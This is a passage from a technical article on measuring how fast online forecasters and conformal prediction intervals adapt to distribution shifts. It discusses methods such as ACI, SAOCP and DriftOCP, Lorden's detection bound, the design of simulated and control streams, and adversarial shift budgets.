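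*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) goes further and starts a new copy at every step. Most copies expire quickly, but those that start at steps divisible by a high power of two last much longer. In the simplest version, the copy from step 501 lasts one step, the copy from step 504 lasts eight and the copy from step 512 lasts 512. At any step, some copies have started recently, so their weights do not depend on how well they did before the shift.

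Over any stretch of *k* steps, this method, SAOCP, is guaranteed to have a total quantile loss that exceeds that of the best fixed width by at most an amount of order *D*√*k*, where *D* is the largest half-width that could be necessary. For a 90% interval, quantile loss is 0.1 for each unit by which the half-width exceeds the error and 0.9 for each unit by which it falls short.

Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that guarantees on loss and coverage don't imply each other without further assumptions. The loss guarantee is also weak over short stretches. If *D* is 10 and the limit is exactly *D*√*k*, it allows an excess loss of 71 over 50 steps. A forecaster that did not react to the shift at all would lose only about 0.21 more per step than one that used the right width, or 11 in total, and would take more than 2,000 steps to exceed the limit. SAOCP may well recover faster than this, but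 the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Detecting a change and starting again

All of these methods adapt continuously. A forecaster can instead keep its interval fixed until there is strong enough evidence that the interval no longer fits, then discard its old errors.

DriftOCP, which Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) propose in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, works in rounds of 3 steps, then 9, 27, 81 and so on. It keeps the width constant within a round, then resets it at the end using only that round's errors. At each step, it also counts how many outcomes fell inside the interval over every stretch that began within the round and ends at that step. If the count over a stretch of *n* steps differs from 0.9*n* by more than a threshold times √*n*, the method raises an alarm and goes back to a round of 3 steps. Checking every starting point matters because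 periods of too much and too little coverage could cancel out over the whole round.

Whether the alarm sounds depends heavily on the threshold, which the paper sets to 24√ln(4τ) for its main theorem, where τ is the step at which the round began. In the running example, the shift falls in a round that began at step 364, so the threshold is about 65. Even 500 misses in a row would only produce a value of 0.9 × √500, or about 20, so the alarm could never sound. A threshold this large makes the proof work for very long streams, but it would be no use over 1,000 steps.

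A threshold of 1.2, which is four standard errors, would give an alarm about 15 steps after the shift. The forecaster then has to learn the new width almost from scratch. It keeps the old interval for 3 more steps, then uses a width based on three errors for 9 steps, with average coverage of about 75%, and a width based on nine errors for the next 27 steps, with about 80%. Coverage doesn't pass 85% until 54 steps after the shift, and detection takes up less than a third of that time.

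Liang and colleagues also prove a limit for methods that set interval widths from past errors. They add up the absolute gap between coverage and its target at every step. For independent data with *N* abrupt shifts in *T* steps, no such method can guarantee a total that grows more slowly than √((*N* + 1)*T*). The total grows even if *N* is 0, because no method can estimate the right width perfectly from a finite number of errors. For example, if a forecaster sets its interval from all its past errors and there are no shifts, its gaps add up to about 15 over 1,000 steps, an average of 1.5 percentage points per step.

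### Weighing hidden states

A forecaster with data from both calm and disturbed periods can treat the two as hidden states and update the probability of each after every error, so it doesn't have to learn the new interval width from scratch.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the calm state and 2 in the disturbed state, and the forecaster starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of calm. After an error *e*, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the disturbed state by the ratio of the two probability densities at *e*, which is ½ × exp(3*e*²/8). An error of 3 multiplies the odds by 14.6, while an error of 1 multiplies them by 0.73, which slightly favours calm. The forecast interval contains 90% of the resulting mixture of the two distributions. A full model would also include a small chance of switching between states at each step, so that the forecaster never becomes too certain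 of either state to respond to new errors.

In the running example, coverage reaches 85% when the probability of the disturbed state is about 66%. The forecaster reaches this point in nine or ten steps on average, much faster than the window of 100 errors, and it is steadier than ACI with a large step size. But it is fast because somebody specified the disturbed state's distribution in advance. If the standard deviation had risen to 4 instead, the forecaster would have widened its interval only to plus or minus 3.29, and coverage would have been 59%.

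### Reading the change from context

Time-series foundation models may be able to do something similar without anyone writing down the states, by adjusting their forecasts to the recent history in their input (in-context learning). *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, can detect a change in this way.

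They trained small transformers on artificial sequences of 30 pairs of inputs and outcomes. A linear rule connected input and outcome until a different rule replaced it between steps 10 and 20. The best possible strategy, which is closely related to the hidden-state calculation, is to make a forecast for every possible date of the change and average the forecasts, weighting each by how well its date fits the data so far. The paper proves that a transformer can approximate this strategy as closely as desired, and the trained models closely tracked it in the experiments.

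The experiments also varied what the models were told about the date of the change. In the main test, the rule changed after step 12, and the researchers averaged the errors over 5,000 sequences. When the change came, models not given the exact date in advance made errors almost ten times their usual size. A model given the date immediately afterwards recovered after one bad step, while the uninformed models took several more. Models given the date in advance avoided the worst errors, but their first forecasts after the change were still vague because they had no information about the new rule. They were also more accurate before the change, because the other models were already allowing for a possible change, which is similar to false widening.

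These results concern the squared error of point forecasts, so they do not show whether a model's intervals would widen. Each training sequence also contained exactly one change, always in the middle third, whereas in general-purpose forecasting the timing of a change is not known in advance. Dudley and colleagues note that their proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

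### Unfamiliar inputs

Methods that monitor inputs for early warning often measure how far a new input is from the training data. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, argue that distance alone can mislead. For example, suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from one number. A model trained only on values near the point where the answer switches will do well on extreme values, even though they are far from its training data, but one trained only on extreme values will do badly in the middle.

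Their method, VIDS, focuses on what the training data doesn't determine. An ordinary Bayesian neural network uses the same range of plausible weights for every input, but VIDS makes that range depend on the input. If one of a model's inputs hardly varied during training, the training data can't show whether its effect is large or small. The size of that effect starts to matter when the input takes a new value, so VIDS makes its predictions less certain. It learns how much less certain to make them by training on many small random samples of the original data, which differ from one another enough to imitate shifts. VIDS would have no basis for widening its intervals in the running example, which has no inputs.

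### The oracle forecaster

The natural upper benchmark for these methods is the oracle forecaster, which is given the true distribution at every step. In the running example, its interval is plus or minus 1.645 up to step 500 and plus or minus 3.29 from step 501. Its coverage is always 90% and its adaptation lag is zero.

A real forecaster cannot react like this to an unannounced shift, because it has to issue the interval for step 501 before it sees an error from the new distribution. The oracle therefore shows how wide an interval should be, but not how soon a forecaster could be expected to reach that width.

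The oracle is given both the date of the shift and its size, whereas the reference models in Dudley and colleagues' experiments were given only the date. Suppose a forecaster learns at step 501 that the standard deviation has changed, but not by how much. After one new error *e*, it can use Student's *t* distribution to issue an interval of plus or minus 6.31 × |*e*|. Averaged over possible errors, this interval has exactly 90% coverage, but its average width is about 20, compared with the oracle's 6.58. The average width falls to 7.7 with five new errors and to 7.1 with ten. Detecting the shift is harder than learning the new width, which takes little time if the forecaster knows the date and can rely on the errors being normal.

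### Lorden's bound

Any method for detecting a change has to trade speed against false alarms. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), the mean of a normal variable rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500, and the detector raised the alarm 60 steps later. With a lower threshold, it would have caught the change sooner but also raised a false alarm at step 112.

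The statistician Gary Lorden worked out the best possible trade-off in 1971. Let *A* be the mean number of steps between false alarms when nothing changes. Let *K* be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, which measures how easy they are to tell apart. To calculate it, take the density of the new distribution divided by the density of the old one at each possible outcome, take the natural logarithm of this ratio, and average it over outcomes from the new distribution. If the distributions are identical, *K* is 0. Lorden showed that, for large *A*, the average delay in the worst case is at least about

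ln(A) / K.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, a 2026 paper on detecting when a language model starts to make things up, explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each new outcome supplies *K* units of evidence on average, and keeping false alarms *A* steps apart requires waiting for ln(*A*) units. The paper estimates *K* at 3.5 for its 33 measurements per word fragment, so with *A* = 100 the minimum delay is 1.3 fragments.

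For errors with mean 0 whose standard deviation rises from 1 to *s*, the divergence is

K = ½(s² − 1 − ln s²).

Doubling the standard deviation gives *K* = 0.807. With *A* = 1,000, ln(*A*) is 6.91 and the minimum delay is about 9 steps. Raising the standard deviation by 20% gives *K* = 0.0377 and, with the same *A*, a minimum delay of about 183 steps. The table shows other cases.

| New standard deviation | Coverage of the old 90% interval | Delay if A = 100 | Delay if A = 1,000 | Delay if A = 10,000 |
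|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 122 | 183 | 244 |
| 1.5 | 73% | 21 | 31 | 42 |
| 2 | 59% | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 42% | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The size of the shift matters far more than the tolerance for false alarms. Allowing ten times as many false alarms saves only 3 steps when the standard deviation doubles.

A simple procedure called CUSUM comes as close to the bound as any procedure can. In the running example, it adds 0.375*e*² − 0.693 to a score after each error *e* and resets the score to 0 whenever it would become negative. Errors from the calm period lower the score by 0.32 on average, and errors from the disturbed period raise it by 0.81. CUSUM raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(*A*), or 6.91. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) credits Lorden with the lower bound and George Moustakides with the 1986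 proof that CUSUM attains it.

Lorden's bound is about alarms, which interval forecasters don't raise, so we count a forecaster's first interval of at least ±2.88 as an alarm. At that width, coverage after the shift reaches 85%. The width depends only on past errors, so this is a valid detection rule, and the bound applies to every forecaster, including ACI and a pre-trained transformer. A tester can estimate a forecaster's *A* by running it on many control streams and recording how long it takes to issue an interval that wide.

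ACI with a step size of 0.05 can recover in about 10 steps, even though it only registers whether each outcome was a hit or a miss. For hits and misses alone, *K* is 0.331, and the minimum delay with *A* = 1,000 is 21 steps instead of 9. ACI recovers faster than this because it has many more false alarms. With a step size of 0.05, two misses in a row lower the working level from 0.1 to 0.01 and widen the interval from plus or minus 1.645 to plus or minus 2.58. Starting from a level of 0.1, the next two outcomes both miss about once in 180 attempts even if nothing has changed.

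The figures of 9 and 183 steps are approximations, not strict minimums. The formula is exact only in the limit as *A* grows, so a good detector could be slightly faster or slower when *A* is 1,000. The formula also gives an average delay, and a single detection can be much faster. Xie and colleagues' detector was lucky to need only 60 steps, because the average delay for so small a shift would be in the hundreds. Finally, the formula assumes independent errors and a detector that knows both distributions exactly. A forecaster that doesn't know what kind of shift to expect will usually be slower.

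### Setting a pass mark

A test of adaptation should use the oracle's interval as the standard for where a forecaster's interval ends up, and Lorden's bound as the starting point for deciding how long it may take to get there. Requiring the oracle's lag of zero is too strict for an unannounced shift, because a forecaster could pass only by issuing wide intervals all the time. Any deadline shorter than the bound has the same problem.

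The tester first chooses how often the forecaster may widen its intervals for no reason. If one false alarm per 1,000 steps is acceptable, the bound for a doubling of the standard deviation is about 9 steps. The tester then adds an allowance, whose size is a matter of judgment, because the forecaster doesn't know the new distribution in advance. A deadline of twice the bound (about 17 steps) is demanding but not impossible, and five times the bound (about 43 steps) is lenient. By the calculations above, the window of 100 errors and ACI with a step size of 0.005 would miss even the lenient deadline, while the variance estimate with a 6% weight would narrowly miss the demanding one.

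The deadline should come with two conditions on width. On the control stream, false alarms should be no more frequent than the tester allowed, which rules out a forecaster that is fast only because it widens its intervals too readily. After the deadline, the average width should be close to the oracle's, perhaps within 10%, so that a forecaster can't pass by issuing infinite intervals. This is reasonable because a forecaster that knows when the shift happened can get within 10% using ten errors from the new distribution.

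The deadline has to depend on the size of the shift. Twice the bound is 17 steps when the standard deviation doubles, but 367 steps when it rises by 20%. The tolerance has to change as well. After a 20% rise, the old interval still covers 83% of outcomes, so a forecaster could reach 85% just by widening it from plus or minus 1.645 to plus or minus 1.73. For a shift that small, a tolerance of 1 or 2 percentage points would better test whether the forecaster has adapted.

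## Building the simulated streams

To apply a pass mark, a tester needs streams with a shift of known size and date. The tester first chooses a base process, which produces the data as they would be without a shift, and then decides what will change, by how much, how fast and when. The tester also adds a control stream, sets the number of repetitions, and writes down the plan before running the forecaster.

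### Three sources for the base process

The base process can be a program that the tester writes from scratch, a recorded series, or a generator fitted to recorded data.

| Source | Does the tester know the correct interval? | How many independent histories? | What does the tester give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified process | Yes | Any number | Every real feature that nobody thought to program |
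| Real series with an injected shift | No | One per series | Exact probabilities, and certainty that the series had no shift of its own |
| Generator fitted to real data | Only if the fitted model has explicit probabilities | Any number | Whatever the fit misses or averages away |

The running example is a very simple, fully specified process. *Noise Titration* (Wang, 2026) uses more complicated ones. It calculates paths from known equations, such as the Lorenz equations, whose solutions are chaotic, and adds normal noise of known variance. In some versions a parameter drifts, and in others the system switches to a different regime. The noise gives an exact distribution around each path, but a forecaster sees only past noisy observations. In a chaotic system, small errors in estimating the present state grow quickly, so the best possible forecast interval may be much wider than the noise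 alone implies. The tester therefore has to decide whether the oracle forecaster knows the exact state or only the past observations.

A program can also lack an important feature of real data without anyone noticing. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python library with 32 generators of artificial time series and reports on small forecasting models trained with it. The models did badly on real hourly data. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly regular daily cycle, the typical artificial series scored 0.03 and the typical real one 0.92. Adding daily cycles to the artificial data cut the models' errors by 43% to 63%. The experiment concerned training data, but a tester can compare artificial and real series in the same way before using a generator.

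A recorded series already has realistic cycles and irregularities. *Tutorial for time series*, from the documentation of MAPIE, a Python library for prediction intervals, takes hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria and subtracts 2 gigawatts from the last 84 hours of a test week. The library's 95% intervals widen about a day after the drop begins. However, the forecaster's inputs include demand in the previous four hours, and the code calculates these inputs before it subtracts the 2 gigawatts. Ten hours into the simulated drop, the forecaster still receives the original, higher figures. In a real drop, such as one caused by a lockdown, it would receive lower figures after an hour and could lower its forecasts. Altering the series before calculating the inputs fixes this problem.

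A change in spread is harder to inject into recorded data. Suppose demand swings between 4 and 6 gigawatts each day. Doubling every deviation from the average makes it swing between 3 and 7, but most of that extra movement is a predictable cycle. Adding independent noise avoids this problem, although the relative size of the shift then depends on the forecaster. If a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1.73 doubles it to 2. The same noise raises a better forecaster's standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.8, a factor of 3.6.

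A fitted generator can produce many histories that resemble one record. SynForecast can fit nine of its generators to an observed series, and neural networks can learn to imitate a whole collection of series. But a fit averages over any drift in the record. A model with constant spread, fitted to all 1,000 steps of the running example, would have a standard deviation of 1.58 throughout, so its errors in the calm period would be 58% too large. Many neural generators produce samples without providing their probabilities, so the tester has to estimate the correct interval from many samples.

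### FinStressTS

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FinStressTS*, built a benchmark from fully specified processes for finance. It has six families, each based on a well-known feature of market returns:

- volatility clustering, where large moves tend to follow large moves;
- volatility that persists over days, weeks and months;
- heavy-tailed shocks and outliers;
- regime switching between rising, stable and falling markets;
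- self-exciting jumps, where one jump makes more jumps likely;
- sparse jumps, with long quiet periods and occasional bursts.

Each family has five versions with different settings, such as more frequent switches or larger outliers, which makes 30 environments. For each one, the program generates 50 related series of 2,000 steps each. Models train on the first 60% of the steps, use the next 20% for validation, and forecast the rest one step ahead from the latest 96 values. The paper reports 15 models, but its results list 17: ten point forecasters, a naive baseline and six models that forecast whole distributions.

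Simple linear models usually gave the best point forecasts. In the basic version of volatility clustering, the average error was 0.797 standard deviations for a model that uses only the previous value and 0.807 for PatchTST, a transformer. Only the spread is predictable in such an environment, so these scores are poor measures of skill. Always forecasting the mean of a normal variable gives an average error of about 0.80.

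The benchmark scores forecast distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to a whole distribution. Lower scores are better. The benchmark computes the CRPS for the sum of the 50 series and divides it by the average absolute size of that sum, so a forecast of exactly zero, made with complete certainty, would score 1. The results include no oracle forecaster. For volatility clustering, an oracle that forecasts the true distribution would score about 0.71 if the sum is normal with mean zero at each step, even when its spread changes.

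DeepAR, a neural network that forecasts a normal distribution with a changing spread, came close to this, with scores of 0.73 to 0.74 in that family. It was the best model in 24 of the 30 environments. TSFlow, which can represent distributions of almost any shape, did better than DeepAR in three of the five environments with sparse jumps. With heavy-tailed jumps, TSFlow scored 0.81 and DeepAR scored 1.05. The paper's conclusion that DeepAR breaks down under regime switching is too strong, because DeepAR scored 0.53 with persistent regimes, while TSFlow scored 0.78. RATD, a diffusion model, scored 1.91, almost twice as bad as forecasting zero with certainty.

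FinStressTS tests whether a model can learn a mechanism, and only indirectly whether it can adapt to a new one. The three market regimes recur, so a model may be trained on all of them, much like a forecaster that weighs hidden states specified in advance. The models do not update after training, and each score is an average over the whole test period. However, the generator holds the regime constant within blocks of fixed length, so a tester could recover the date of every switch and measure coverage at each distance in time from it. Sun, Liu and colleagues leave online adaptation to future work.

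### What changes, how much and how fast

The tester should write the shift as an explicit operation with parameters, such as "multiply every error after step 500 by 2". Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, propose that every test case include the operation, its parameters and a difficulty score along with the altered data. They want parameters that a specialist would recognize, such as the size of a surge in demand or the failure rate of a sensor, so that results show under which conditions a model fails. They also argue that a model that has memorized the original series has not been trained on the altered one. This only partly protects the test, since the model may still have memorized the data before the shift or been trained on data from similar generators.

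The size of a simulated shift only has meaning relative to the series. The default spike in SynForecast is ten units, which is very large if the standard deviation is 1 and negligible if it is 1,000. Even relative size can be a poor guide to difficulty. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on nine pairs of conditions in road traffic data, such as weekdays and weekends, and measured how far apart the readings in each pair were. The models' errors stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine pairs. In one data set, the change from weekdays to weekends had the smallest measured distance of the three shifts but raised errors by up to 29%.

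Part of the explanation is that these models standardize their context, the stretch of recent history they receive as input. They subtract its mean, divide by its standard deviation, make a forecast, and reverse both operations. If *f* is such a model and *x* its context, then for any positive *a* and any *b*,

f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b.

If a model's forecasts shift and scale with its context, adding 1,000 to the whole context and the outcome also adds 1,000 to the forecast. The error doesn't change, even though the old and new data are 1,000 apart. The ends of a forecast interval shift and scale in the same way, so doubling the context and the outcome doubles the interval's width and leaves its coverage unchanged. Giving such a model a context taken entirely from after the shift therefore tests very little.

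A tester who knows the process can measure the size of a shift in two better ways. The coverage of the old interval after the shift shows how much harm the shift would do if the forecaster didn't react. The Kullback-Leibler divergence *K* from Lorden's bound shows how quickly a detector could detect the shift.

A tester can fix a few shift sizes or draw them at random. *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses a single strength setting between 0 and 1 for shifts in mean, trend and variance. For variance shifts at full strength, the higher standard deviation is between 2 and 6.7 times the lower one. At half strength it is between 1.5 and 2.9 times, and the shift disappears as the setting approaches 0. Because these ranges overlap, a half-strength shift can be larger than a full-strength one. Random sizes cover more possibilities, but fixed sizes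 make it easier to compare forecasters.

A gradual shift needs an end point as well as a rate. *TEFL* (2026), which proposes feeding a forecaster's past errors back into it, tests the idea on three real data sets by adding a shift that grows linearly from the midpoint of the data to the end. Such a stream can show whether a forecaster keeps up with a continuing change. To measure the adaptation lag after a completed change, the shift has to level off early enough to leave time for recovery.

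### Where the shift falls

In most published tests, a model makes a single multi-step forecast from a fixed date. The result then depends on whether the shift comes before or after that date. Sprangers and colleagues measured the size of this effect.

The experiment used five batches of 300 artificial monthly series. Each series had 144 observations, and three methods were compared on forecasts of the last 18. Every series also had a second version with a single level shift, three times the series' median standard deviation, at a chosen position. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from 12 months earlier. AutoETS fits exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values, to the whole history. NHITS is a neural network that received only the latest 18 observations before the forecast period.

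The measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's average error by the average error of Seasonal Naive over the earlier data. Both versions used the divisor from the unshifted series, because a shift in the earlier data would have increased the divisor and made the forecasts look better. Without a shift, MASE was 1.012 for Seasonal Naive, 0.807 for AutoETS and 0.716 for NHITS. The table shows how much the shift added to MASE.

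| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 observations before the forecast date | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| 36 before | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| 18 before | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.334 |
| 6 before | 1.140 | 0.150 | 1.393 |
| 1 before | 1.620 | 1.441 | 1.903 |
| 6 after | 1.140 | 1.280 | 1.333 |

When the shift came six observations after the forecast date, no method had any sign of it. Each method's normal error plus the increase came to 2.15, 2.09 and 2.05, so the three did almost equally badly. No method can foresee a shift without a warning in the inputs, so a test without one is fair only if the tester wants to know whether long-range intervals allow for occasional shifts.

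With the shift six observations before the forecast date, the test measures how well each method recovers. AutoETS had a total error of 0.96, while the other two methods were above 2.1. Seasonal Naive did exactly as badly as when the shift came six observations into the forecast period. Half of the 12 months it copies are from before the shift, so 12 of its 18 forecasts are at the wrong level, the same number as with the later shift.

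NHITS was hardly affected once the shift was well outside its 18 observations. The 0.334 at the edge of that range has a standard error of 0.229, so it is too uncertain to interpret. The experiment used one size of shift and one type of base process. It also measured only point forecast error, and a method could move its forecasts to the new level quickly but still produce intervals of the wrong width.

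A single run of a stream covers all these positions, because the forecaster gains one post-shift error to use at each step. Coverage at each distance from the shift gives the adaptation lag.

The stream has to run long enough after the shift for the old errors to leave the forecaster's context. Bishi and colleagues gave their models a context of 512 steps. With a shift after step 500, some of the old errors would still be in that context when the running example ends at step 1,000. The tester would need to extend the stream to at least step 1,100 to see what happens once those errors are gone. The timing of the shift should also vary in some of the runs because it can affect the results. DriftOCP, for example, resets its intervals on a fixed schedule when it detects no change, so a shift just before a reset does less harm than one just after.

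### The control stream

ACI's intervals fluctuate all the time, and a few large errors can widen them by chance, so the shift may not be why an interval widens after step 500. Comparing each shifted stream with its own control separates the effect of the shift from chance.

For the running example, the program draws 1,000 numbers from a standard normal distribution. The control stream uses them unchanged as its errors. The shifted stream uses the first 500 unchanged and doubles the rest, so an error of 1.1 at step 503 becomes 2.2. The forecaster should issue identical intervals on both streams through step 501, because it has seen identical data. Any difference before step 502 comes from a fault in the program or a random choice inside the forecaster. DtACI, for example, picks one of its copies at random at each step, so the tester has to make those choices the same for both streams. From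 step 502 onwards, the shift causes every difference between the two sets of intervals.

Pairing also reduces noise. For two results *X* and *Y*, such as a miss on the shifted stream and a miss on the control,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The covariance is zero if the streams use separate random draws and usually positive if they share them. Suppose a tester wants to estimate how much a shift raises the miss rate of an unchanged 90% interval. If the standard deviation doubles, sharing the draws cuts the variance of the estimate by 35%, from 0.332 to 0.214 per pair. If the standard deviation rises by only 20%, sharing cuts the variance from 0.231 to 0.066, so the tester needs less than a third as many repetitions. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports reductions of more than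 tenfold in some disease simulations.

Programmers often try to pair two runs by starting the random number generator from the same seed. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why this can fail. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but not what the program uses each one for. In their example, a simulated vaccine has no effect but requires one extra random draw for each person who receives it. Every later event then gets a different number, so the two epidemics diverge. The same would happen in a forecasting test if the run with a shift used an extra draw to choose the shift's date and then took its errors from the same sequence.

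One remedy is to use separate random sequences for separate purposes. A stricter one is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "error at step 503", so that the order of the draws doesn't matter. The tester can then run a shift of size zero, which should reproduce the control exactly. Any mismatch proves there is a fault, but this check can miss some faults.

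Before generating anything, SynForecast draws a separate seed for each base series and three more for changepoints, anomalies and missing values, even if the user has switched those features off. It then generates the base series and applies the changes to it, so switching on a changepoint can't alter any earlier values. The library's automated tests check that the unaffected values are identical down to the last bit.

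These tests exist because six generators in an earlier version drew all three kinds of change from one sequence, so switching on one change could move another. Sprangers and colleagues also reviewed 11 other generators and found none that guaranteed an unchanged base series. They work for Nixtla, which develops SynForecast, and chose the review's criteria themselves.

A tester can change the level or spread of a series after generating it. To change how each value depends on earlier ones, for example by altering the coefficients of a GARCH model, the tester has to have the program change the parameters while it generates the series. The shifted and unshifted versions can still use the same random draws, so that their paths are identical until the shift.

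### Repetitions and the written plan

A single pair of streams can give a lucky or unlucky result, so the tester repeats the experiment with new random draws. The number of repetitions depends on the precision required, and the tester should fix it before seeing any results, to avoid stopping when the results look good.

The same document should also list the parameters of every shift, the seeds, the software versions, the tolerance, the deadline, and what will count as a failure. Software versions matter because the same seed can produce different numbers after an update. Sprangers and colleagues wrote down their expectations and rules on 13 October 2026, after trial runs but before the main experiment. Their document is weaker evidence than a public registration would be, because it was internal and they had already seen earlier results on the same evaluation data.

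In one experiment, the researchers removed families of generators from the training data to see which ones mattered. The plan specified 10 repetitions, so readers can see that the researchers later changed the number to 20, which they did before the launch. Four families had an effect that both models confirmed with 20 repetitions, compared with only one family with 10. The researchers report both results, so readers can judge how much depends on the change.

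### A design for the running example

A small design for the running example has three kinds of shift, three sizes, two speeds and a control. The shifts change the spread, the level, or both. The design includes the combined shift because real shifts often change both.

Let *z(t)* be the standard normal draw at step *t*. The error at that step is

e(t) = m(t) + s(t) × z(t).

On the control stream, *m(t)* is 0 and *s(t)* is 1 throughout. On the shifted streams, they have the same values up to step 500. In a sudden shift, they jump to the new values *m* and *s* in the table at step 501. In an incremental shift, they move there in equal steps and arrive at step 600:

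m(t) = m × (t − 500)/100 and s(t) = 1 + (s − 1) × (t − 500)/100.

The three small shifts each reduce the coverage of the old 90% interval to about 73%, the medium ones to 59% and the large ones to 42%. The last column gives Lorden's bound for a sudden shift, at a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 steps.

| Kind | Size | New mean *m* | New standard deviation *s* | Oracle's width | Lorden's bound (steps) |
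|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Small | 0 | 1.5 | 4.93 | 31 |
| Spread | Medium | 0 | 2 | 6.58 | 9 |
| Spread | Large | 0 | 3 | 9.87 | 2 |
| Level | Small | 1.03 | 1 | 3.29 | 13 |
| Level | Medium | 1.42 | 1 | 3.29 | 7 |
| Level | Large | 1.85 | 1 | 3.29 | 4 |
| Both | Small | 0.8 | 1.25 | 4.11 | 18 |
| Both | Medium | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.93 | 7 |
| Both | Large | 1.85 | 2 | 6.58 | 3 |

A small change in spread takes more than twice as long to detect as a small change in level, although both cause the same share of misses. The deadline should therefore depend on the kind of shift as well as its size. The bound assumes a sudden change, so for incremental shifts the tester can measure the lag from step 600 and compare the interval's width with the oracle's during the change.

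The oracle's widths for level shifts apply to a forecaster that can move the centre of its interval. A forecaster that can only widen its interval needs a width of 5.40 after the medium level shift, so the tester should decide in advance which width to use as the standard.

Nine shifts at two speeds make 18 shifted streams, which share one control stream. With 100 sets of random draws, the 19 streams require 1.9 million forecasts. These would take about 35 hours at the roughly 15 series per second that Bishi and colleagues measured for TimesFM. All 19 streams in a set are identical up to step 500, so the tester can make the first 501 forecasts once per set and reuse them, which cuts the time to about 18 hours.

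The design covers a range of ordinary shifts, none picked to exploit a particular forecaster's weaknesses. A tester who wants to know how badly the intervals can fail also needs adversarial shifts.

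## Choosing the shifts that do most damage

A tester can find an adversarial shift by letting an adversary, usually a search program, choose it. The shift it finds depends on the information it has about the forecaster and on what it is allowed to change.

### What the adversary knows

The most powerful adversary sees each interval before it chooses the outcome. It can put every outcome just outside the interval, so only an infinitely wide interval is sure to cover the outcome.

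Suppose the forecaster is ACI with a step size of 0.05, and every finite interval misses. Three misses push its working level below 0, and each further miss is followed by nine infinite intervals. Long-run coverage is still 90%, as Gibbs and Candès guarantee for any sequence of outcomes.

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) defines an adversary that must commit earlier. In each round, the adversary chooses a probability distribution for the outcome, using everything that happened in previous rounds, and then the forecaster issues its interval. This order does not protect a forecaster that follows a fixed rule, because the adversary can calculate the next interval from past data. A forecaster that sets its interval width partly at random is harder to anticipate.

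Their method, MVP, guarantees coverage separately for each width it issues, so it can't offset finite intervals that always miss with infinite ones that always hit. The guarantee requires a known limit on the size of the errors. It is also loose over short periods. For a width the forecaster has used *n* times, the permitted gap in coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, which is 0.14 for 50 uses even before any constants.

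An adversary that chooses distributions can either fix the whole schedule before step 1, knowing the forecaster's method but not the random draws, or watch the stream and react. A reactive adversary could wait until ACI's working level drifted up to 0.15, which narrows the interval to plus or minus 1.44, and then double the standard deviation. Coverage at the next step would be 53% instead of 59%.

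Reactive adversaries suit tests of forecasters that face real opponents, such as fraudsters who watch how a bank responds. But they give each forecaster a different stream, which makes forecasters harder to compare. A schedule fixed in advance can target one forecaster's weaknesses just as carefully, and the tester can then run every other forecaster on the same stream.

### Why the adversary needs a budget

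The test can be uninformative even if the adversary cannot control individual outcomes. If the adversary could multiply the standard deviation by ten at every step, an interval that was exactly right for the previous step would cover only 13% of outcomes. Every forecaster would fail, and the tester could not tell which one adapts best.

The tester therefore sets a shift budget that limits the size, number, timing and kind of changes. In the running example, a budget might allow the standard deviation to change once, to any value between 0.5 and 2. The change could start anywhere from step 201 to step 800 and take up to 100 steps. The mean would stay at 0.

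*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example of what happens when the size of a shift isn't limited. A model predicts whether patients have a disease, partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test, since doctors order more tests for sick patients. If the adversary can change testing rates without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The model would perform terribly there, but such a hospital is unlikely to exist.

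Thams and colleagues instead limit how far the log-odds of a test can move from their current values. They prefer this to letting the adversary pick the worst-hit fraction of patients, because that can produce the same absurd hospital, as it does in their example for any fraction below 27%. Specialists can also more easily judge a limit expressed in testing rates or standard deviations.

### The largest shift is not the worst

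A large shift causes more misses per step, but it is also easier to detect, so the forecaster corrects its intervals sooner. The adversary therefore will not always use its whole budget for size.

Suppose a forecaster keeps its interval at plus or minus 1.645 until an optimal detector raises an alarm, then switches straight to the correct width. The shift comes after step 500, leaving 500 steps. Lorden's formula, with false alarms 1,000 steps apart, gives a delay of 6.91/*K* steps, where *K* is the divergence between the new and old distributions. The shift therefore costs

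extra misses = (new miss rate − 0.1) × (the delay or 500 steps, whichever is shorter).

| New standard deviation | *K* | Delay (steps) | Steps at the old width | Miss rate at the old width | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.0025 | 2,808 | 500 | 11.7% | 9 |
| 1.12 | 0.0139 | 498 | 498 | 14.2% | 21 |
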